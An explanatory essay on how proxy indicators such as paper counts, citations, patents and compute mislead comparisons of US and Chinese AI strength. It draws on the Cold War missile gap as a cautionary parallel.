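# Misleading Proxy Indicators of National AI Strength

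## What it means to measure a country's AI strength

Governments, think tanks and newspapers often compare countries by their strength in artificial intelligence. Nobody can observe that strength directly, so the comparisons rely on countable substitutes, called proxy indicators, such as research papers, patents, test scores, researchers and computer chips. Most compare the United States with China, which are well ahead of all other countries in building advanced AI.

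In 2026, indicators of national AI strength disagreed, in large part because they did not all measure the same thing. China led the world in AI papers, citations and patents, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States had about 23 times China's private investment in AI and most of the world's AI computing power. By the count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it had 72% of the computing power the industry has added since 2022, and China had about 10%. In April the Stanford report said the gap in quality between the two countries' best models had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead. On 1 May CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, put the strongest Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the American frontier. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around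 3% as its main figure. A month later, Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, put the American labs six to nine months ahead.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to many models to compare their scores. Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train, run and experiment with models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model in CAISI's evaluation, is open-weight, so CAISI could test its own copy on cloud chips. Outsiders can use most American frontier models only through the developers' own services.

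A few organisations supply most of the figures. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has produced the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, since 2017. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, ranks countries by their share of the most-cited research in dozens of technologies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates compute and keeps databases of chips, data centers and models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and Chinese models for the US government. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, which counts CAISI's work among its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so CAISI has an interest in the results. These organisations also use one another's data. The AI Index takes its count of notable models from Epoch AI's database, so agreement between the two on that number doesn't confirm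 it. Epoch's staff compile the database by hand, and it isn't a complete count.

### Four meanings of "AI strength"

AI strength can refer to a country's resources: its chips, researchers, money and electricity. These are poor substitutes for one another. Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem for his company and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. China has also produced more energy than the United States since 2010. If a country lacks chips, another billion dollars or another power station adds little to its AI strength.

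AI strength can also mean research output, the papers and patents that a country's scientists and engineers produce. Published research is an odd measure of *national* strength, because foreigners can read it. Vaintrob, in an overview based largely on data from 2022 and earlier, argued that Chinese AI relied heavily on work published abroad, which would mean that American papers added to China's strength as well as America's.

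Most people who ask which country is ahead probably want to know what each country's best models can do. Testers can examine only the models they have access to, and CAISI's trend covers publicly released models. A country may also have a capable model without being able to produce the next one unaided. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer that uses distillation may score close to the leader without showing that it could have done so alone.

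Finally, strength can mean how much a country uses AI in its economy and armed forces. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that about 28% of the US population had taken up generative AI, which ranked the country 24th in the world, while Singapore stood at 61%. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The United States can rank 24th in adoption while its firms earn far more than China's because American companies sell abroad, and one business customer can outspend thousands of casual users. China leads in installing industrial robots. Hardly any figures on military use are public.

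Switching from one meaning of strength to another can lower a country's rank considerably. Vaintrob cites work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who took the usual indicators of scientific and technological power in general and separated those for innovation from those for diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. China's average rank for 2020 was 34 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, which put it near Russia.

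### How a proxy goes wrong

A proxy is informative only if it varies with the quantity it stands for. One way to test this is to imagine two versions of the same country, one strong in the relevant sense and one weak, and ask whether the indicator would differ between them. Suppose China's universities would publish roughly as many AI papers whether or not its companies could train a frontier model. Then counting those papers, however carefully, would not help us judge whether the companies can train one.

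A proxy can also become less reliable over time. Until about 2022, parameter counts in notable models rose steeply and were a reasonable rough guide to the effort behind a model. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion in the three years since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of their largest models, so the biggest systems are missing from the data. Stanford HAI notes that training compute, which outsiders can estimate without the developer's help, kept rising. Someone looking only at parameter counts would conclude that models had stopped growing.

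There are five common ways for a proxy to fail:

1. It measures the wrong thing. A country's total compute is a loose guide to its best models, because, as Epoch AI points out, a lot of AI compute sits outside the top labs.
2. It misses part of the total. Records of legal chip sales leave out smuggled chips, which may have made up a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate.
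3. It is not comparable across countries. In late 2025 Alibaba's cloud division and OpenAI each had annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion, but Alibaba's figure includes ordinary web services that have nothing to do with AI.
4. It arrives late. When Ostrovsky compared the two countries' researchers in January 2026, the conference data on where they worked ended in 2022.
5. People change their behaviour because someone is counting. Vaintrob suggests that financial rewards for publishing and for registering patents explain part of China's high totals.

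Analysts can repair some of these faults more fully than others. Even a rough estimate of smuggled chips improves a compute total. But more accurate counting doesn't fix an indicator that measures the wrong thing, and may make it more misleading by making it look precise.

### The missile gap

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI strength is harmful. A government that overestimates its rival has reason to race and be less cautious, while one that underestimates its rival has reason to relax until something surprises it. The debate over AI regulation also depends on this judgment. Vaintrob describes some people who think the United States has a significant lead, and therefore has room to regulate even if that slows it down, and others who think the race is neck and neck. When DeepSeek, then little known, released its R1 model in January 2025, industry watchers called it a "Sputnik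 moment", which suggests they had underestimated China.

The original Sputnik moment led American intelligence agencies to greatly overestimate Soviet missile strength. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach American cities from Soviet territory, and in October it put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. That December the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a declassified internal review. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. The U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the agencies approved in February 1960, gave a lower forecast of 140–200 launchers for mid-1961. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron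 Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, reprints that forecast beside the number of launchers that later analysis established.

| Date | Launchers by later count | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961 the agencies were too high by a factor of at least 35.

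American analysts' best evidence was Soviet test flights, which they could follow by radar and intercepted signals. They were confident they had detected nearly all the successful ones. The flights showed a powerful and reliable missile, and the analysts took continued testing as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. But the missile was enormous, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in it for long. In about 1958, the Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and continue work on a better design. The tests were therefore excellent evidence that the Soviets could build an ICBM, but poor evidence of how many they would build. The figure of 500 ICBMs had an even weaker basis. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces it to an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers, which analysts had supported with an assumption about how many the Soviets would need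 to hit their American targets. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence used the same number for missiles.

Some evidence pointed against a large missile programme. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. The estimators replied, with some justification, that they had photographed too little of the country to conclude anything from not finding missiles. A stronger check was to look for other signs that a large programme would have left. Using information from American missile contractors, the CIA analyst Roland Inlow estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of anything like that.

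The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, repeatedly gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the defence budget, gave the lowest, and theirs were closest to the truth. An estimator's interest in the result is therefore a reason to check a figure, but it does not show that the figure is wrong.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in an unpublished briefing note of February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers because the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary. He felt he had to give them because the missile was too serious a threat and the people planning American defences wanted figures.

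Direct counting settled the question of how many long-range missiles the Soviets had. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told the CIA and the British that the great Soviet missile force was a bluff. That September, the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10–25 launchers, which still proved somewhat high. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. The United States was already ahead by then, and probably had been since 1959, but the shock of 1957 had led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

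The same document kept the estimate of medium-range missiles at 250–300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union had few of the missiles that Americans were arguing about but many medium-range ones, and a single figure for "missile strength" would have hidden this.

In 1961, satellites helped settle how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had, because launchers are physical objects that can be counted with enough photographs. AI analysts cannot expect similar help. Even with a perfect inventory of China's AI chips, they would still have to infer what Chinese models can do, or how much Chinese firms and soldiers use them.

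## Paper and citation counts

Research papers are the easiest sign of AI strength to count, because they name their authors and the authors' employers, and their reference lists show whose work they used. But to get a national total, an analyst must choose a database, decide which papers are about AI, divide the credit when authors come from several countries, and decide whether to count every paper or only the most cited ones. Any of these choices can change the totals, and sometimes which country ranks first.

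### How a national count is made

ASPI gets its data on papers from Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and conference proceedings. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the AI Index chapter on research, uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue that also includes preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review). The chapter counts only work in English. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, merges six sources, one of which supplies research in Chinese.

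There is also no agreed definition of an AI paper. ASPI searches titles and abstracts for keywords, while Stanford HAI and CSET each use software that classifies papers by topic. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It counts only papers that OpenAlex has tagged as "AI" or "machine learning", so it excludes computer vision papers with neither tag.

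Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the world's roughly 258,000 AI papers in 2024 to China. Hung, also using OpenAlex data for 2024, puts China's share at 33.1%. The two define AI differently, but most of the gap comes from missing addresses. OpenAlex had no country for 39% of the papers in Stanford HAI's set, and Stanford HAI includes those papers in the total. Excluding them raises China's share to about 29% and the American share from 7.3% to 12%.

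Missing addresses in a publication database can also make a country appear to be in decline. In 2024, the American share of papers fell by three percentage points while the share with no known country jumped. Stanford HAI thinks the jump probably reflects changes in the database's records, so those changes may also explain some of the American fall.

Then there is the problem of papers with authors in more than one country. Whole counting gives every country on a paper one full credit. Fractional counting splits a single credit among the authors. Suppose countries A and B produce four papers between them, each with five authors:

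| Paper | Authors | Whole: A | Whole: B | Fractional: A | Fractional: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 from A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 from A, 1 from B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 from A, 1 from B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 from B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Share | | 50% | 50% | 65% | 35% |

The countries are level under whole counting, but A has almost twice as much as B under fractional counting. Both results are valid. Whole counting measures how often a country's researchers took part, while fractional counting estimates how much of the work they did, assuming all authors contributed equally. Stanford HAI and CSET count whole papers, while Hung and ASPI count fractions. ASPI (2024) explains that whole counting would give too much weight to papers with dozens of authors.

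American and Chinese researchers often work together, so some highly cited AI papers count toward both countries' totals. CSET found that in 2021, 28% of the highly cited AI papers with an American author also had a Chinese one. The same papers made up about 17% of China's total, which implies that China had roughly 1.6 times as many highly cited AI papers as the United States.

Most analysts don't want to give a forgettable paper the same weight as an important one, so they set a citation threshold. ASPI and CSET count papers in the top 10% by citations. Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, which is a far stricter test, since 100 out of 258,000 is about 0.04%. The United States does better on this list than it does on total papers:

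| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The 2024 counts may still change as those papers collect citations. They also depend on whether Hong Kong is counted with China. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. These can't simply be added to China's 41, because a paper with authors in both places counts for both. But if at least six of the 15 had no mainland co-author, China and Hong Kong together had more of the top 100 than the United States.

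CSET showed how much these choices matter by running an analysis similar to ASPI's on its own data for 2018 to 2022. ASPI had found that China produced more highly cited machine learning research than the United States, and that the two countries were about level in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. CSET found the United States ahead in both, although China was ahead in AI as a whole. CSET's analysis differed from ASPI's in its database, how it found relevant papers, how it split credit and which group of papers it used to set the top 10%. Because all four differed, we can't tell which of them put the United States ahead.

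### ASPI's tracker

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries in 74 technologies by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers published over five years. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist, reports that China came first in 66 of them and the United States in the other eight, based on papers from 2020 to 2024. The 2026 update moved the window forward by a year and raised China's count to 69. One of the three technologies in which China overtook the United States was natural language processing, where the American lead had been narrow.

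ASPI's The Strategist wrote in 2025 that the tracker shows research performance in a technology, not a country's overall strength in it. Its article on the 2026 update, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, also distinguishes research effort from a country's current technological level. But the article's full headline describes China as "moving towards monopoly" in ever more technologies, without mentioning research.

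The word "monopoly" comes from ASPI's "technology monopoly risk" rating. The rating is high when the leading country has at least three times the research output of the runner-up and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. Both conditions depend entirely on highly cited papers. Machine learning received the high rating in 2026, when American companies had the strongest models. Unlike a business monopoly, publishing most of the good papers on a subject doesn't keep competitors out. ASPI's argument is a forecast that the expertise behind the papers will later turn into industrial and military dominance.

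### Citations from home

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how useful papers are, because researchers everywhere tend to cite work from their own country more than its share of the literature would predict. This home bias is stronger in some countries than in others. In *Paper tiger*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured it using 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading English-language journals between 2000 and 2021. Chinese papers received 57.2% of their citations from China, while American papers received 37.1% of theirs from the United States.

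These percentages don't show bias yet. A large country will get many citations from home even if nobody plays favourites, simply because it has many researchers who could do the citing. So Qiu and colleagues worked out what we should expect without any bias. If a country publishes 15% of the world's papers, then about 15% of the citations to its work should come from home. The bias is whatever exceeds that:

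home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of the world's papers

China published about 14.9% of the papers over the period, so its home bias was 57.2 − 14.9 = 42.3 percentage points. The American home bias was 37.1 − 21.2 = 15.9 points. Iran and India came closest to China, at 23.2 points each.

To correct the ranking, the economists reduced each country's home citations to the expected number and left foreign citations unchanged. China keeps about 26 of every 100 home citations and the United States about 57. This is equivalent to multiplying a country's total citations by one minus its home bias. China's total falls from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million. Britain and Germany started with 13.8 million and 12.2 million and lost less, so China drops from second place to fourth. The United States falls from 81 million to about 68 million and stays far ahead.

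Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence that a good part of the excess in home citations is undeserved. In countries with a strong home bias, papers citing work from their own country were less likely than foreign papers to be on the same topic as the work they cited. They also mention earlier research suggesting that Chinese scholars cite colleagues and powerful figures who may later review their proposals. However, a high home share could also arise because foreigners overlook good Chinese papers, in which case the correction unfairly penalizes China. The study doesn't try to separate these causes.

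The ranking that puts China fourth also covers 22 years, during which China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%. The older papers, few of them Chinese, had the most time to gather citations. China would probably rank higher if only papers from 2021 were counted.

The study covers the natural sciences, engineering and medicine, and only one of its 20 fields is computer science, so we should be careful about applying it to AI. It also includes only citations to journal articles, while conference papers and preprints made up nearly half of the AI publications Stanford HAI counted for 2024 (about 62,000 of each). The direction of the bias probably carries over to AI, because China had the largest home bias in every field except space science and pharmacology, including computer science.

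The size of home bias in AI citations is unknown, but using the figures for all science gives a rough estimate of its effect. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, China received 20.6% of all AI citations and the United States 12.6%. Multiplying each share by one minus the country's home bias gives 11.9% and 10.6%, which reduces China's lead from eight percentage points to about one. If home bias is stronger in AI than in science generally, the United States could be ahead.

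International co-authorship also makes citation counts harder to interpret. CSET found that 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited between 2010 and 2022, compared with 10% of its papers without them. "Highly cited" here means the top 10%, so an average paper has about a 10% chance of qualifying. China's purely domestic papers, the bulk of its output, were therefore roughly average by world standards, and the gap doesn't show that Chinese research is poor without foreign help. The joint papers may do well partly because the best Chinese scientists find foreign partners most easily, and because authors in two countries have two sets of colleagues who might cite them.

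The 33% and 10% figures also cover all fields of science. CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI papers came from work without any foreign co-authors. The all-science figures are therefore weak evidence that Chinese AI research depends on foreigners.

### Papers and frontier models

Even a perfect count of papers and citations would be a poor guide to who can build the best models, because the companies that build them publish less and less of their important work. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities only one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models in its data on code access. The number of industry papers in the yearly top 100 fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024.

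Secrecy probably lowers the American count more than the Chinese one, since the leading American labs are among those that withhold the most research. Hung cites research showing that highly cited AI scientists are especially likely to leave universities for technology companies, and argues that this helps explain the falling American share of papers. When such a scientist joins a frontier lab that withholds its research, the country's paper count falls even though its AI capability probably rises.

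Cash rewards for publishing can also raise output without adding much knowledge. Vaintrob suggests that they explain part of China's high totals. This fits with a practice journal editors know well, in which authors split one study into several thin papers, as makes sense when a university pays by the paper. The extra papers raise the national count, but we learn nothing new about the country from them.

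China's share of AI papers has also risen and fallen in ways that its AI ability can't have. In Hung's figures, it rose from 18.3% in 2005 to 28.7% in 2010, fell to 17.0% in 2015, and climbed to 35.9% in 2025. I doubt this share is a good measure of the country's skill at AI, because it would imply that China lost two fifths of its ability in the five years after 2010.

AI tools have made papers much easier to produce. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on the server's blog. Submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two papers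 a month, and rejected papers count toward the limit. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month.

Not all of these papers are junk. arXiv allows authors to use AI tools, and Boboris credits the tools with making parts of research faster and easier. But a paper now represents less human effort than it did in 2023, and the drop probably differs between countries, because authors who gain the most from an extra paper have the most reason to let a model write it. The AI Index's publication figures stop at 2024, so they don't yet include most of the surge.

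Counting only papers above a citation threshold gives limited protection against inflated paper counts when the threshold is a percentile. If researchers in a field publish 1,000 papers, 100 are in the top 10%. If they publish another 1,000 that nobody cites, the top 10% grows to 200, and 100 papers that previously fell short become "high-impact". The new papers also add to the citation counts of the papers they cite.

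In an extreme case, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. They covered 372 problems, and the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had produced the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). One person would need 30 years to submit them all to arXiv under the new limit.

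OpenAI's release of the manuscripts might not change the American total of AI papers. The manuscripts are in a GitHub repository, which paper databases may not index, and most of them are about mathematics rather than AI. If a database did include them and classify them as AI papers, the American total would rise by 722. Neither zero nor 722 is a sensible measure of the release, which was strong evidence of what an American model could do.

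### The Allen Institute's forecast

In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American research institute, forecast in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* when China would pass the United States in the most-cited AI papers. They fitted straight lines to each country's share over the previous five years and extended them until they crossed. They expected China to pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. In 2018 the American share of the top 10% was 29% and the Chinese share was 26.5%, so China looked close to passing the United States in that group.

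Cady and Etzioni used a crude method to assign institutions to countries. They treated any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American, so Alibaba was counted as American. But they found that fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had a .com affiliation, so this can't have mattered much.

The forecast was about research, as its title made clear. The Star's *Researchers* (2019) reported it under a headline that China was overtaking the United States "in artificial intelligence", but explained in the text that the analysis covered papers.

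The forecast did well on papers. In CSET's later count, which used a different database and its own definition of AI, China passed the United States in the top 10% of papers in 2016, so the crossover may have happened before anyone predicted it. The top 1% is harder to check because the available figures use other thresholds. Hung puts China at about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025 and the United States at 13% to 14%. That study also reports an average of about 38 citations per Chinese paper by 2025, which would be implausibly high for papers less than a year old, so its citation figures need some caution. The United States still led in the much smaller top 100 in 2024.

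The headline was wrong about models. The online edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, which has newer counts than the printed chapter, lists 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones for 2025. In May 2026, CAISI still put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind. China passed the United States in highly cited AI papers around 2016 to 2020, but several years later it had not done so in models. Dismissing the 2019 figures as paper-churning would also have been a mistake, because China's researchers had been improving all along and the country went from a distant competitor to a close second.

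### Did the papers foreshadow DeepSeek?

When DeepSeek's R1 model sent American technology shares down in January 2025, The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming* argued that ASPI's tracker had already shown China's strength in AI. Chinese institutions had published 36.5% of high-impact machine learning papers between 2019 and 2023, against 15.4% for the United States. The five leading institutions in machine learning research were all Chinese. Tsinghua University, where several key DeepSeek researchers had studied, ranked second.

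Paper counts are plausibly linked to a country's ability to build AI because universities that produce good papers also train good researchers, whom companies hire. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his core team was all local, with nobody who had trained or worked abroad for long. ASPI's numbers were evidence for the modest claim that China had enough skilled researchers to build a strong model, and people who were astonished by DeepSeek in 2025 could have learned something from them.

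The stronger claim, that paper counts predict who will be good at a technology, has several problems. DeepSeek makes language models, and in natural language processing The Strategist puts the American share at 24.8% and the Chinese share at 24.1%, nearly a tie. In machine learning China's share was more than twice the American share, which would suggest that China leads in models rather than being a strong second. In CSET's rerun the United States was ahead in both fields. If the result depends on which database the analyst picked, paper counts gave only a weak warning of China's strength in language models.

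A forecast without a date is also hard to prove wrong. The Strategist calls five-year research performance a lead indicator of future capability but doesn't say how many years ahead it predicts. By ASPI's count, China passed the United States in machine learning papers in 2017. If Chinese models take the lead in 2030, ASPI could say that the indicator worked with a 13-year delay, and if they don't, that the delay is longer.

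A fair test would fix the predictions before looking at the outcomes. Someone could use paper shares from 2005 to 2010 to predict which country's companies would lead in each of the tracker's technologies ten years later, then check every prediction. The Strategist mentions solar cells, electric vehicles and smartphones as industries where Western firms lost early advantages. These cases are useful, but ASPI picked them knowing how they turned out, and the article doesn't show that China's paper output rose before its manufacturing did. The research might have followed the industry instead.

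The test would also need to compare paper counts with other predictors. A simple rule such as "the country that leads now will lead in ten years" would be right for many technologies, and a count of companies or spending might be too. Paper counts are useful predictors only if adding them makes these predictions more accurate. For AI, the obvious alternative predictor is access to advanced chips, which Liang named as his company's main problem.

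In 2026 The Strategist reported that, in the tracker's newest results, India ranked second, ahead of the United States, in 16 technologies, and Iran had overtaken the United States in smart materials and biofuels. Few people today would expect Iranian companies to beat American ones in biofuels. If ASPI wrote down which of these leads it expects to turn into better products, and by what year, it could test its indicator properly and could earn the credit it claimed after DeepSeek.

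## Patent totals

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention in one country, usually for 20 years. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Patents look like a stricter measure than papers, because an applicant pays fees and a government examiner checks that the invention is new. China also has a larger lead in patents than in papers. Stanford HAI credits China with 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States with 12%.

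### What a patent total counts

A patent office may take years to grant or refuse an application, so application counts are more up to date than grant counts, but they include ideas that no examiner has accepted. China's office received 1.83 million applications in 2024 and granted 1.04 million patents, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. WIPO's *Patents highlights* notes that the application figure excludes utility models, a cheaper kind of protection that China grants after only a light check.

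A patent applies only where it was granted, so a company that wants protection in China, Japan and the United States needs three patents for one invention. Analysts call such a group a patent family, and many count each family once. The counting rules vary. According to Our World in Data (2025), CSET's dataset treats a whole family as granted if any office has granted any part of it.

To compare countries by patent totals, an analyst has to assign each patent to a country. WIPO's July 2026 report on generative AI used the inventors' place of residence, and found that inventors in China had published over 43,000 patent families in two years, according to the National Law Review. Other analysts use the office that granted the patent, which is simpler but can mislead. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the organisations with the most AI patents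 at each country's office. Five of the top ten at the US office are foreign (Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba), while all of the top ten at the Chinese office are Chinese. Counting by office therefore inflates the US total with foreign companies' patents.

### Why the best labs may not patent

Drug companies patent their products because competitors can buy a pill and analyse it. An AI lab's training methods run inside its own data centers, where competitors can't see them. A patent would disclose those methods, and the lab would struggle to prove that a competitor had copied them. Patent law also treats algorithms as abstract ideas, which are hard to patent unless the applicant ties them to a specific technical use, according to the data site Voronoi, which cites CSET.

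Few of the organisations with the most patents are also among those with the most models. The table compares Fang and colleagues' patent ranking with Stanford HAI's count of notable models in 2025.

| Organisation | Rank in AI patents at its home office | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | At most 1 |
| Microsoft | 2 | At most 1 |
| Google | 4 | 12 |
| OpenAI | Outside top 10 | 19 |
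| Anthropic | Outside top 10 | 7 |
| Tencent | 1 | At most 1 |
| Baidu | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | Outside top 10 | 4 |

Some of this mismatch comes from the periods the rankings cover, not from secrecy. The American ranking counts patents from 1976 to 2023 and the Chinese one from 2010 to 2023. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and a company that young would rank low even if it patented everything. Still, a country could gain a frontier lab without any visible change in its patent total.

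### Which patents are about AI?

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so analysts have to estimate which patents count. The US office's researchers trained a classifier to identify AI patents and released the results in 2021. Of the patents it flagged, 40.5% were really about AI (its precision), and it flagged 37.5% of all true AI patents (its recall). Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the office's labelled examples and reported 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall.

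The size of the total depends on both:

patents flagged = true AI patents × recall ÷ precision

If there are 1,000 true AI patents, the two classifiers give:

| | Flagged | Truly AI | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US office, 2021 | 926 | 375 | 551 | 625 |
| Fang and colleagues | 941 | 913 | 28 | 87 |

The totals are almost the same, both close to 1,000. But about 60% of the patents in the older classifier's total are not about AI. The total looks plausible because the number of AI patents it misses nearly equals the number of non-AI patents it includes, so a plausible total is weak evidence that a classifier works. Anyone who used the old list to find which companies or fields were strong in AI would mostly have been studying patents unrelated to AI.

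The contrast between the two classifiers is probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because they come from different tests. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025), the US patent office's own account, explains that the older figures come from 368 patent documents drawn at random from outside the training data. Fang and colleagues tested theirs on part of the training collection, whose non-AI examples the office had picked because they were far from AI. Those examples did not cite the AI examples and mostly belonged to different technical classes, which made them easier to distinguish from AI patents than borderline cases would be. On the random documents, even human examiners reached a precision of only 34.8%.

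Fang and colleagues have better evidence from a second check. They took the patents that only one of the two classifiers had flagged and looked at how closely citations tied them to patents that both had flagged. Those flagged only by the new classifier were more closely tied than those flagged only by the other. The new classifier is probably a real improvement, but I wouldn't expect 97% precision on ordinary patents.

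The US office has also replaced its 2021 classifier. Pairolero and colleagues hand-checked a small sample of documents that the old and new versions classified differently. On these, the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one. Stanford SCCEI, a centre that studies China's economy, published a brief on Fang and colleagues' paper. The brief, *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, says the official classifier finds fewer than four in ten true AI patents, but this describes the old version.

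Even in the new version, the total depends on a cutoff the user chooses. It gives each document a score from 0 to 1 and counts the document as AI if the score is above the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, it flags about 50% more documents a year than the old version did. Matching the old total requires a cutoff of 0.93. Of the 2.6 million documents that at least one version flagged, 55% were flagged by only one.

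### Two counts of China's lead

The two most recent large counts differ in both their totals and the size of China's lead:

| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, patents granted in 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| Stanford HAI, families granted in 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |

The difference in years can't explain this, because Stanford HAI's worldwide total rose by only 8% over that period and the later counts are the lower ones.

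Most of the difference in totals comes from the definition of AI. Fang and colleagues follow the US patent office's broad definition, which includes "planning and control", a field hard to separate from ordinary automation. They count about a fifth of all patents in both China and the United States as AI patents. Stanford HAI searches for AI terms in titles and abstracts and adds patents with certain classification codes. It counts roughly 9% of all Chinese grants and 5% of American ones as AI patents. Searches of this kind tend to miss many AI patents. Pairolero and colleagues point out that CSET's version found about 75,000 AI patents and applications worldwide for 2020, while the US patent office's classifier found nearly 150,000 in the United States alone. Stanford HAI also counts each patent family only once, which lowers its totals further.

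The ratios differ partly because the two studies assign patents to countries differently. Fang and colleagues count a Samsung patent from the US office as American. Stanford HAI assigns the whole patent family to the office that granted it first, so the same invention may count as South Korean. Stanford HAI's method removes more patents from the American count than from the Chinese one, because foreign companies hold so many American patents. Its description of the method doesn't mention utility models. If some were included, they would raise only China's count, since the United States doesn't have them.

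Fang and colleagues' American count also looks incomplete. They count 227,499 US patents granted in 2023 across all subjects. The US office granted 319,815 in 2024, 4,570 more than the year before, according to The Star's *China dominates global patent race with record filings* (2025). That implies about 315,000 for 2023, so more than a quarter seem to be missing from their count. Their Chinese total is only about 3% below WIPO's. If the missing patents are as likely to be about AI as the rest, the corrected ratio is about 2.8, even further from Stanford HAI's 6.2.

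In 2023 China also granted about 2.9 times as many patents of all kinds as the United States. On the broad definition, about a fifth of each country's patents are about AI, so China's lead in AI patents is about the same as its lead in patents overall. China looks unusually focused on AI only under the narrower definition.

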